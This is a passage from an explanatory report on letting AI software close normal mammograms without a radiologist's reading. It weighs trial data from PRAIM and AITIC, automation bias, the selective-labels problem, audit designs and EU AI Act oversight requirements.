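The search works only if some recorded feature distinguishes the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without one, no algorithm can do better than searching blindly. The woman described earlier, who has ordinary images and a strong family history of breast cancer, presents this difficulty.

Suppose that 10,000 women have images like hers and 10 of them have cancer. A score of 0.1% is right for the group, so the model is well calibrated. But if 500 of these women have a strong family history and 4 of the 10 cancers are among them, their risk is 0.8%. A programme that treats scores below 0.2% as normal files all 10,000 exams that way, although the 500 women's risk is above its threshold and their exams should be read.

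Doku separates uncertainty that comes from missing data, such as a film with few ratings, from uncertainty that comes from missing context, such as a change in viewers' tastes. Abstaining on the predictions with the fewest past ratings reduced the average error when whole groups of viewers or films were new. When tastes had changed over time, abstaining on 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035. Abstaining where five models disagreed most worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25%.

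Disagreement among the five classifiers is unlikely to flag the woman with the family history, because they all receive the same ordinary images. Her images would not be unusual by a distance measure either. If she has cancer, follow-up will reveal it only after the delay that screening is meant to prevent.

It would help to give the patient's history to the rejector, or to write a rule that sends every woman with a strong family history to a radiologist, much as NICE recommends that a dermatologist review patients with the darkest skin types. The radiologist must then receive the history too, because with only the images she would have no more information than the classifier had. She must also be able to order another test if the mammogram looks normal.

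## What experts find in cases the AI would close

A programme could check AI-closed cases by having experts read them too, with the power to overturn the AI's answer. The main objection is that where the model is more accurate than the expert, she may introduce more errors than she corrects, and reading these cases takes time that other patients need.

### How a second look can add errors

In the three-type example, the model gets 14 of the 700 type A cases wrong. Suppose the expert reviews all 700, corrects half of those errors, and overturns 3% of the 686 right answers. She removes 7 errors and adds about 21, so the total rises from 14 to 28. The total stays at or below 14 only if she overturns no more than about 1% of the right answers. Reviewing answers that are 98% right reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

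A reviewer can meet that standard without being more accurate than the model overall, as long as she makes different mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* describes a sample of emergency brain scans in which the radiologists and the AI never missed the same haemorrhage. When their misses don't overlap, a radiologist's second reading could in principle catch every haemorrhage the AI misses.

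Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists who could see the AI's answer while checking CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When they overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed none, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Many of the overrides may therefore have been wrong, but treatment could have cleared some real clots by then, and fewer than 4% of all patients had a follow-up scan.

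In breast screening, whether experts should still read the exams an AI would close depends on how many cancers they find in those exams, and how many recalls and hours of work it takes to find each one. Simply counting errors isn't enough, because a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall.

### The yield in PRAIM

PRAIM can report these numbers because radiologists still read the exams the AI tagged "normal". In the control group, neither reader used the viewer that displays the tag.

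| | Tagged exams, AI group | Tagged exams, control group | Untagged exams, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 | 93,915 |
| Consensus conferences | 8,032 | 5,454 | 16,542 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 6,565 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 1,177 |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12.5 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 46 | 6 |

Across both groups, the tagged exams led to 16% of all recalls but only 1.6% of the cancers found.

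Median reading times in the AI viewer were 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 seconds for unclassified ones, but these figures understate the workload because some readings took much longer. Eisemann and colleagues report means of 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for all others. If readers in the control group worked at the same speed, they spent about 93 hours reading tagged exams per cancer found, compared with about 3 hours for untagged exams. Tagged exams also required 218 consensus conferences per cancer, compared with 14 for the others.

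In the earlier table of screening thresholds, one reading costs 1 and a needless recall costs 3. On that scale, finding one cancer among the control group's tagged exams cost about 8,700, nearly all of it for readings. The needless recalls alone cost 136 per cancer found, more than the 100 assigned to a missed cancer in most rows of that table.

At those weights, the objection is right, and reading the tagged exams is a net loss. A programme that gives missed cancers much more weight could still decide to read them, especially since most of these recalls were fairly mild. In the control group, only about one in 14 women recalled after a "normal" tag had a biopsy.

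### Whether a visible tag weakens the check

Readers found cancer in tagged exams about half as often in the AI group as in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20.

One possible cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a mammography experiment in which the AI sometimes wrongly suggested downgrading a correct finding, and experts were as likely as trainees to be misled. PRAIM's viewer could have added to this effect, since one tab showed only tagged exams for faster reading. A radiologist who uses that tab sees hundreds of normal exams in a row and knows that the software has tagged them all as normal.

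Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might use automation bias to prevent false alarms, because radiologists would be less inclined to recall women whose exams carry it. But that reluctance could also make them dismiss a real tumour.

The data can't show that this happened. The difference is based on only 45 cancers, and one at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer, so the two groups may have differed in their readers and patients.

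The recall figures suggest that the readers in the two groups differed. Readers in the AI group recalled 12.3 women per 1,000 tagged exams, compared with 10.8 in the control group, although automation bias should have lowered that number. The AI group also had a higher recall rate over all exams, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for readers and tags. The counts for tagged exams were not adjusted this way. Radiologists who recall more women may have used the AI viewer more often.

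The two groups also weren't cleanly divided by whether readers could see the tag. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other could have found the cancer without it. Some readers in the control group had seen the tags in the worklist. If the tag does weaken the check, both overlaps would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Finally, the counts leave out every cancer in patients who were not recalled. If the AI group's tagged exams happened to contain fewer cancers, its readers may have caught just as large a share of them. Follow-up should reveal some of the cancers that both readers missed.

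A trial that showed the tag on a random half of the exams would avoid self-selection, but it would need about 520,000 tagged exams to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.13 and 0.23 cancers per 1,000. At PRAIM's tagging rate, that means screening about 920,000 women, twice as many as in PRAIM.

### If nobody read the tagged exams

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI group had filed every tagged exam as normal without reading it. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. Its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than the control group's, and its rate of consensus conferences 19.4% lower.

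This calculation subtracts only the cancers that the AI group's readers found in tagged exams. If seeing the tag made those readers miss others, the calculation understates how many cancers a programme would miss if it gave up independent readings.

The two groups' yields give a rough range for the effect of leaving these exams unread. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, radiologists would find 7 to 13 fewer cancers. The programme would avoid 615 to 700 recalls, nearly all of healthy women, and save 113,000 readings, or about 1,200 hours at the mean reading time. In PRAIM, detection rose by about 100 cancers per 100,000 women with AI support (confidence interval 30 to 170). Even the low end of that interval, 30, is more than twice the largest estimated loss of 13.

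### The unread exams in AITIC

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an earlier Swedish simulation study, from 2020, which concluded that software could close many exams without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. In another simulation, described in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, software reduced the workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with sensitivity no worse than the radiologists'.

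AITIC closed a similar share of exams in a working programme. The 19,917 closed exams contained 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found. That is 0.55 per 1,000 exams, between two and four times the rate in PRAIM's tagged exams.

Tomosynthesis accounts for most of the difference. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, according to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's workload figures for each type of imaging imply that the software closed about 10,800 ordinary mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis exams. That works out to about 0.19 cancers per 1,000 ordinary mammograms, in line with PRAIM, and 0.98 per 1,000 tomosynthesis exams. With so few cancers, neither rate is precise, but chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 3% of the time.

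In the thin slices, radiologists may see faint tumours that the software overlooks, or the software may be worse at reading this kind of image. Other research doesn't settle which. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites pooled reader studies in which AI was more accurate than radiologists on tomosynthesis, but warns that few such studies exist. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (Mathur, McNally and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies have tested AI support on tomosynthesis in real clinics.

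The case for leaving exams unread depends on the type of imaging. In AITIC, standard reading took about 2,000 readings to find each cancer among the tomosynthesis exams the AI would close, and more than 10,000 among the ordinary mammograms it would close. A programme might reasonably leave those mammograms unread and keep reading the tomosynthesis exams.

### The woman whose cancer is missed

In AITIC, standard reading caught the 11 cancers in exams the AI would have closed. A programme that adopted the AI strategy would have given these women a normal result.

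One defence of the trade is that nobody knows before the mammogram which women the AI strategy will fail but standard reading would have helped. At that point, a woman who has cancer is more likely to have it found under the AI strategy, so she might prefer it even though she could be one of those women.

But she could have had the same gain without closing any exams, because the extra cancers came from exams that radiologists read with AI support. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, studied a year of screening in which their unit used AI to support double reading. If AITIC had combined its AI-supported readings with standard reading of the low-risk exams, it would have found about 239 cancers. The AI strategy found 228, a loss of 11 compared with the best available alternative.

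The AI strategy gives up those 11 cancers to save 39,834 readings. How well the saving justifies the loss depends on what the programme does with the time. At AITIC's rates, that many readings would be enough to screen about 55,000 more women under the AI strategy and find roughly 400 cancers among them. This assumes that the programme has enough machines and clinics for the extra women, and that they have cancer as often as the women in the trial. If a shortage of radiologists is what keeps those women from being screened, reading every low-risk exam also leaves cancers unfound, in women nobody can identify. If the programme only cuts its costs, a woman whose cancer went unread has a much stronger complaint.

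The benefits and risks also fall on different women. The gain in detection went mainly to women who had ordinary mammography, while nine of the 11 cancers in closed exams were in women who had tomosynthesis. The argument that every woman should expect to benefit doesn't hold for the tomosynthesis group, unless the saved time helps them in some other way.

Cancers also differ in how dangerous they are, so comparing the number of extra cancers found with the number missed doesn't show how many deaths the AI strategy would prevent or cause. The strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers than standard reading but 35% more cancers in situ, some of which might never have caused harm. Most of the 11 cancers in exams the AI closed were subtle on the images, but a tumour that is hard to see may still be dangerous.

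Many patients would reject the trade for a different reason, the lack of a radiologist's oversight. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* reports strong opposition among patients to AI that interprets images on its own. A woman may care whether anyone looked at her exam, even if the chance of missing a cancer is small.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol make a more general case for dividing cases between AI and experts. In *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, they argued that AI and radiologists should have separate jobs because radiologists with AI help often do no better than without it. Some ignore good advice, which is called *automation neglect*, and others follow bad advice. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's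 *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

Rajpurkar and Topol proposed three models. In the first, the AI starts the work, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first and the AI drafts the report. The third, case allocation, gives some cases to the AI alone, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that they favoured case allocation, one form of which has the AI rule out normal cases. They did not argue for full automation and wanted pilot programmes to measure accuracy and later patient outcomes before wider use.

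Much of the support comes from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which Rajpurkar took part and AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found similar neglect of AI advice in an experiment where it was a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. At a conference described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed that AI read the cases on which it is confident, and that clinicians see its advice on the others only when they are unsure. He also has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, which according to Radiology Today is developing systems to detect many conditions in a single scan.

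Other researchers, not replying directly to the editorial, draw the opposite conclusion about assistance. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites growing evidence that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives the example of 61 readers assessing prostate MRI scans, whose sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1% with AI help. In AITIC, radiologists with AI support also found more cancers in the exams they read. The claim that assistance fails is therefore too general, and it is weakest in breast screening, where the evidence for letting AI close cases is best.

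The same review holds that a radiologist must supervise every use of AI, both to keep patients safe and to ensure that someone is legally responsible. Yet it allows highly automated systems to filter out clear-cut cases, as long as all the ambiguous ones go to experts. PRAIM's 45 cancers and AITIC's 11 were in exams the software had classed as clear-cut. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, radiologists welcomed AI that interprets mammograms under human supervision. But supervision may mean reading every exam or only tracking how often the software fails, and these require very different amounts of work.

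Automation bias and neglect are good reasons to hide the AI's answer from a radiologist while she forms her own opinion, but not to keep the exam from her. She and the AI could read the same images separately, as two radiologists do in a double-reading programme. The argument against having her read every exam the AI would close is the low yield, which differs widely between types of imaging.

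## Ways to keep a check on AI-closed cases

When radiologists stop reading AI-closed exams, the programme also stops collecting the records it would need to find out whether closing them was right. An archive from before deployment holds the model's answer, an expert's answer and, eventually, the true answer for every exam. After deployment, the routine records have gaps:

| | Model's answer | Expert's answer | True answer |
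|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred exam | Yes, if the system stores it | Yes | Within weeks if the programme recalls the woman, otherwise only from follow-up |
| Exam closed as normal | Yes | None | Only from follow-up |

Researchers call this a *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a true answer. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained only on the cases with a true answer has to extrapolate to the rest and may be wrong about them. The usual deferral methods don't solve this, since nobody can assess either the human or the machine on cases without a true answer. The 2018 paper uses decisions on which human experts consistently agree, while earlier work used cases on which they disagreed. Neither approach helps with a closed exam, because no human has made a decision on it.

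Follow-up may show that the model missed a cancer, but it can't show whether a radiologist would have found it. A rejector learns from cases where only the model or only the radiologist was right, so an exam the AI closed without a radiologist's reading can't be used to retrain it, however long the follow-up.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) analyze deferral as if it were a medical treatment. They define its effect on a group of cases as the expert's accuracy on those cases minus the model's.

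The effect of deferring is easy to calculate for deferred cases if the system stores the model's hidden answers. In the example with three types of case, the effect of deferring type B is 10 percentage points. On one set of chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found an effect of 21 points on the deferred cases when the model kept 80% of the X-rays. The effect was as high as 26 points for men, but for women it was smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own cases, but only on the deferred ones.

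Their second method, *regression discontinuity*, uses only the expert's answers on deferred cases and the model's answers on closed ones. Students who just reach the cut-off for a scholarship are much like those who just miss it, so a later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the scholarship. Similarly, cases just above and just below a deferral threshold are nearly alike, except that an expert decided the first group and the model decided the second. Suppose the expert is right on 88% of cases just above the threshold and the model on 91% of those just below. The model is then about 3 percentage points more accurate near the threshold, and the programme could let it close slightly more cases.

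This worked well on 50,000 artificial cases. When the model kept 20% of cases, the estimated effect of deferring at the border was −36 points, so the system was deferring too much. When it kept 60%, the effect was +49 points, so it was deferring too little. When it kept between 40% and 50%, where the system was most accurate, the estimate was close to zero. On real data, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because the test sets were small.

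In breast screening, the method also requires the true answer on both sides of the threshold, so the programme still has to wait for follow-up on the closed exams. The method assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the score, and Palomba and colleagues warn that this may fail if experts try harder on cases they know the model has deferred. It also assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the result on another, which is doubtful if the mix of cases changes how experts read.

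Above all, the estimate applies only at the threshold. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes 24 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening in exams the AI had scored from 1 to 7 out of 10. Seven of these exams scored 7, but eight scored 4 or less, including three that scored 1. If a system closed every exam scoring 7 or less, comparing exams on either side of that threshold would provide no information about those eight.

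Palomba and colleagues suggest combining data from places with different thresholds. If one site closed exams scoring up to 5 and another closed those scoring up to 7, researchers could estimate the effect for the scores in between, provided accuracy varied with the score in a similar way at both sites. This would not tell them about exams that both sites close, so someone would still have to read some of those.

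### What a random audit can detect

In a random audit, radiologists read a random sample of the exams the AI closed. The audit only adds readings, so no patient loses one they would otherwise have had. Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical and unethical to let chance decide which cases go to an expert, which is a fair objection if some patients lose a reading as a result.

Missed cancers are rare, which makes them hard to catch with a small audit. In AITIC, standard reading found 11 cancers in the 19,917 exams that the software closed. A 1% audit would cover 199 of those exams and have about a one-in-ten chance of including any of the cancers. Finding none would be weak evidence about the miss rate, because it would be compatible with any rate up to about 15 missed cancers per 1,000 closed exams, more than double the cancer detection rate among all screened women.

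If a share p of closed exams contains a missed cancer, an audit of n exams has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one such exam. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. The table gives the audit size for several purposes. Its reading times assume one minute per exam, a deliberately generous figure from *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). The measured mean in Norway was 41 seconds and the median 25.

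| Purpose of the audit | Closed exams to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of including a missed cancer, at AITIC's rate of 0.55 per 1,000 | 5,400 | 90 hours |
| The same, at the rate of 0.23 per 1,000 in PRAIM's control group | 12,800 | 213 hours |
| 80% chance of noticing that AITIC's rate has doubled | About 16,000 | About 270 hours |
| 95% chance of including a missed cancer after a fault has raised AITIC's rate tenfold | 540 | 9 hours |

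The third row allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rate hasn't changed. An audit can therefore reveal a disastrous fault quickly, but it needs many more readings to reveal a moderate one.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every cancer she is shown. If she recognises only half, the figures double. Cancers with low AI scores can be hard for people to see too. When Norwegian radiologists reviewed the 24 low-scoring cancers, knowing they were cancers, they rated five of the exams negative and 14 probably benign. They considered only the other five visible.

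Few sites could run such an audit alone. Norway's 16 breast centres each screened between 5,635 and 24,857 women in 2024. If they closed the same share of exams as AITIC did, the smallest would close about 3,600 a year. Even auditing all of them would fall short of the 5,400 in the first row. The whole country would close about 157,000 a year, so a national audit could reach 5,400 by sampling 3.4% of them.

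At AITIC's rate, those 157,000 exams would contain about 87 cancers that standard reading would have found, and the audit would include three of them. The women with the other 84 could benefit only if the audit led the programme to change its threshold or software in time for their next screening.

### Other ways to find errors

Random audits are one of several checks that a programme could combine.

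| Method | What it can catch | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A higher error rate from any cause, if radiologists can see the cancers | Months, or over a year at a small site | Thousands of readings per estimate |
| Outcome follow-up | Cancers that neither the model nor a reader saw | Two years or more | Links to cancer registries, and reviews of old images |
| Sampling weighted towards the threshold | Mostly errors in exams the system nearly deferred | Similar to a random audit | Somewhat fewer readings |
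| Second independent model | Individual errors that the two models don't share | Almost none | Another licence, and readings of the flagged exams |
| Planted known cases | Auditors who miss cancers, not errors by the model | Weeks or months | Extra readings for each auditor |
| Blinded human reading of every closed exam | Individual cancers that a reader can see | Almost none | Half or more of the labour that closing exams saves |
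| Deferring more cases | Individual cancers just below the old threshold | Almost none | More readings and recalls |

Of these methods, only outcome follow-up can find a tumour that every reader and model would overlook. But many interval cancers don't result from reading mistakes. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 of them from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who re-examined the screening images found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases and none in the other 82. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that radiologists reviewing 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis classed eight as missed and another ten as showing significant minimal signs.

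A programme can get a clearer signal by counting only the interval cancers that were visible on the images from an earlier AI-closed exam. The review of those images should include exams of healthy women, because reviewers who know there is a tumour are more likely to see one.

Confirming that a woman was healthy can take even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* required two later negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up, for a sample of exams with high AI scores and no cancer diagnosis.

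Changes in the model's scores give a much faster warning. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test in which Google's mammography software ran on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without affecting anyone's care. The data had shifted enough from the earlier tests that the software needed a new threshold. Monitoring for such a shift costs very little and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It can show that something has changed, but not whether the model is making more errors, so it works best as a trigger for a larger audit.

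Weighted sampling aims to learn more from each reading. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) applies the idea to training by choosing, for each case, which expert to ask and with what probability. Its method needed at most one expert's answer per case and was about as accurate as training on every expert's answers. An audit could read 10% of closed exams with a score of 7 and 1% of the rest. To estimate the overall cancer rate among closed exams, the programme would count each cancer found at a score of 7 as 10 cancers and each cancer found among the rest as 100.

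Judging by the Norwegian cancers, the gain would probably be modest. If each score covers a similar number of exams, cancers were only about twice as common at a score of 7 as in closed exams overall. Auditing only the exams scored 7 would therefore take about half as many readings to include one cancer, but it would miss 17 of the 24, including the AI's most confident errors. Including a 1% sample of the lower-scored exams would avoid excluding those cancers entirely, but each cancer in the sample would count as a hundred, so a single one would change the estimate a great deal.

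A second model can examine every closed exam and send the suspicious ones to a radiologist. Suppose it flags 5% of AITIC's closed exams, and that these include five of the 11 cancers. Radiologists would find up to five cancers in about 1,000 readings, whereas 1,000 randomly chosen exams would include about half a cancer on average. The 5% and the five cancers are invented, but a programme can measure the real figures on its archive before it buys anything. *High risk score* ran two AI models on about 130,000 past exams from one Norwegian hospital. Models trained on similar images may miss the same cancers. A second model also can't show how many errors it shares with the first, so the random sample is still needed.

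A programme could test its auditor by adding known cancers to the exams she reviews, as Evans and colleagues did. At AITIC's rate, she would meet one missed cancer in about 1,800 exams, so the prevalence effect could make her overlook it. If she finds 40 of 50 planted cancers, the programme can divide the cancer rate she finds in the closed exams by 0.8 to allow for those she misses. This works only if the planted cancers are as hard to see as the real ones, so old exams with cancer and a low AI score would be better than obvious tumours.

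An auditor's opinion is also more useful if she doesn't know that the AI has closed the exam, so the programme could mix audited exams with deferred ones and hide the AI's output on both. The GEMINI study's way of handling disagreements would suit an audit. Its human readers couldn't see the AI's opinion, and when only the AI favoured a recall, two or three senior readers decided with the help of the AI's marks. If the two disagreed in an audit of closed exams, the radiologist would be the one to find the exam suspicious. A panel could then review it before anyone recalled the woman, which would limit the false alarms that the audit adds.

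A programme could extend blinded reading to every closed exam, with one reader instead of two. Norway's figures suggest that this would take little of radiologists' time. Radiologists at the breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening exams. At one minute per reading, leaving 157,000 exams unread would save about 4.2 working years, or 6% of their time, and keeping one reader would halve that saving.

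Small changes in recall could matter more. Hovda and colleagues calculate that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 working years. They also warn that local validation and continuing quality assurance take time from radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who may all be scarce. For a country in this position, the case for leaving exams entirely unread is weak. It is stronger where reading takes up more of radiologists' time, or where women go unscreened because nobody is available to read their exams.

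The last option is to defer more cases than the most accurate rule would. If AITIC's 11 cancers were spread across the scores like the Norwegian ones, lowering the cut-off from 7 to 6 would send about three of them back to radiologists, who would have to read roughly a seventh of the closed exams. Where the model is more accurate than the expert, though, some of the expert's added decisions will be worse than the model's.

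Extra deferral makes the most sense at the start, when a programme has little evidence about its model. Saketos and colleagues use a cautious lower bound that produces this early deferral. Montreuil and colleagues give a bonus to experts whose answers might still prove valuable after correction, so that their system doesn't stop consulting them after a few poor results. Both methods explore less as evidence grows, so a programme that starts this way would still need a small permanent random sample to notice later changes.

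For a national programme, the best way to estimate how often the system fails is probably to combine registry follow-up with a random sample of AI-closed cases, read blind and pooled across sites. A second model adds some protection for individual women at a modest cost.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

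According to the law firm DLA Piper, most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so their manufacturers will have to provide for human oversight and monitor the devices after sale. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports that the start date for these duties has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had wanted to apply the requirements through the existing medical device regulations alone, but the final compromise keeps both sets of rules. This could still change under a proposed reform described in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the European Commission would write equivalent rules into the device regulations.

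It is unclear whether a programme can comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act if nobody reads the exams that AI closes. Hovda and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring humans to oversee AI decisions in health care. For that reason, and because European guidelines recommend double reading, they consider replacing one of two radiologists the largest cut in workload currently possible. They add that the Act doesn't define "overseen", and that a future definition might allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

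The wording of Article 14 can support either side. It requires that the overseer be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which suggests that she should have access to individual cases. But for certain kinds of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, it also requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical devices, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend a person to confirm every medical result.

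If oversight means that a supervisor watches error rates and adjusts thresholds, Article 14 is a reason to run audits. The supervisor has to be able to notice when the system behaves abnormally, and without an audit she gets her best evidence about the exams the AI closed years late.

Medical device regulators approve a product for a stated use, and autonomous reading needs its own approval. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration gave such approval to IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. Neither the American clearance nor the European certificate for Transpara, the mammography software that AITIC tested, covers ruling out exams autonomously. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from its manufacturer ScreenPoint Medical, describes Transpara as an aid for physicians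 to use while they read and says that decisions about patients shouldn't be based on it alone. A hospital that copied AITIC's strategy today would therefore be using the software outside its approved purpose, even if the AI Act allowed exams to be closed without a human reading them.
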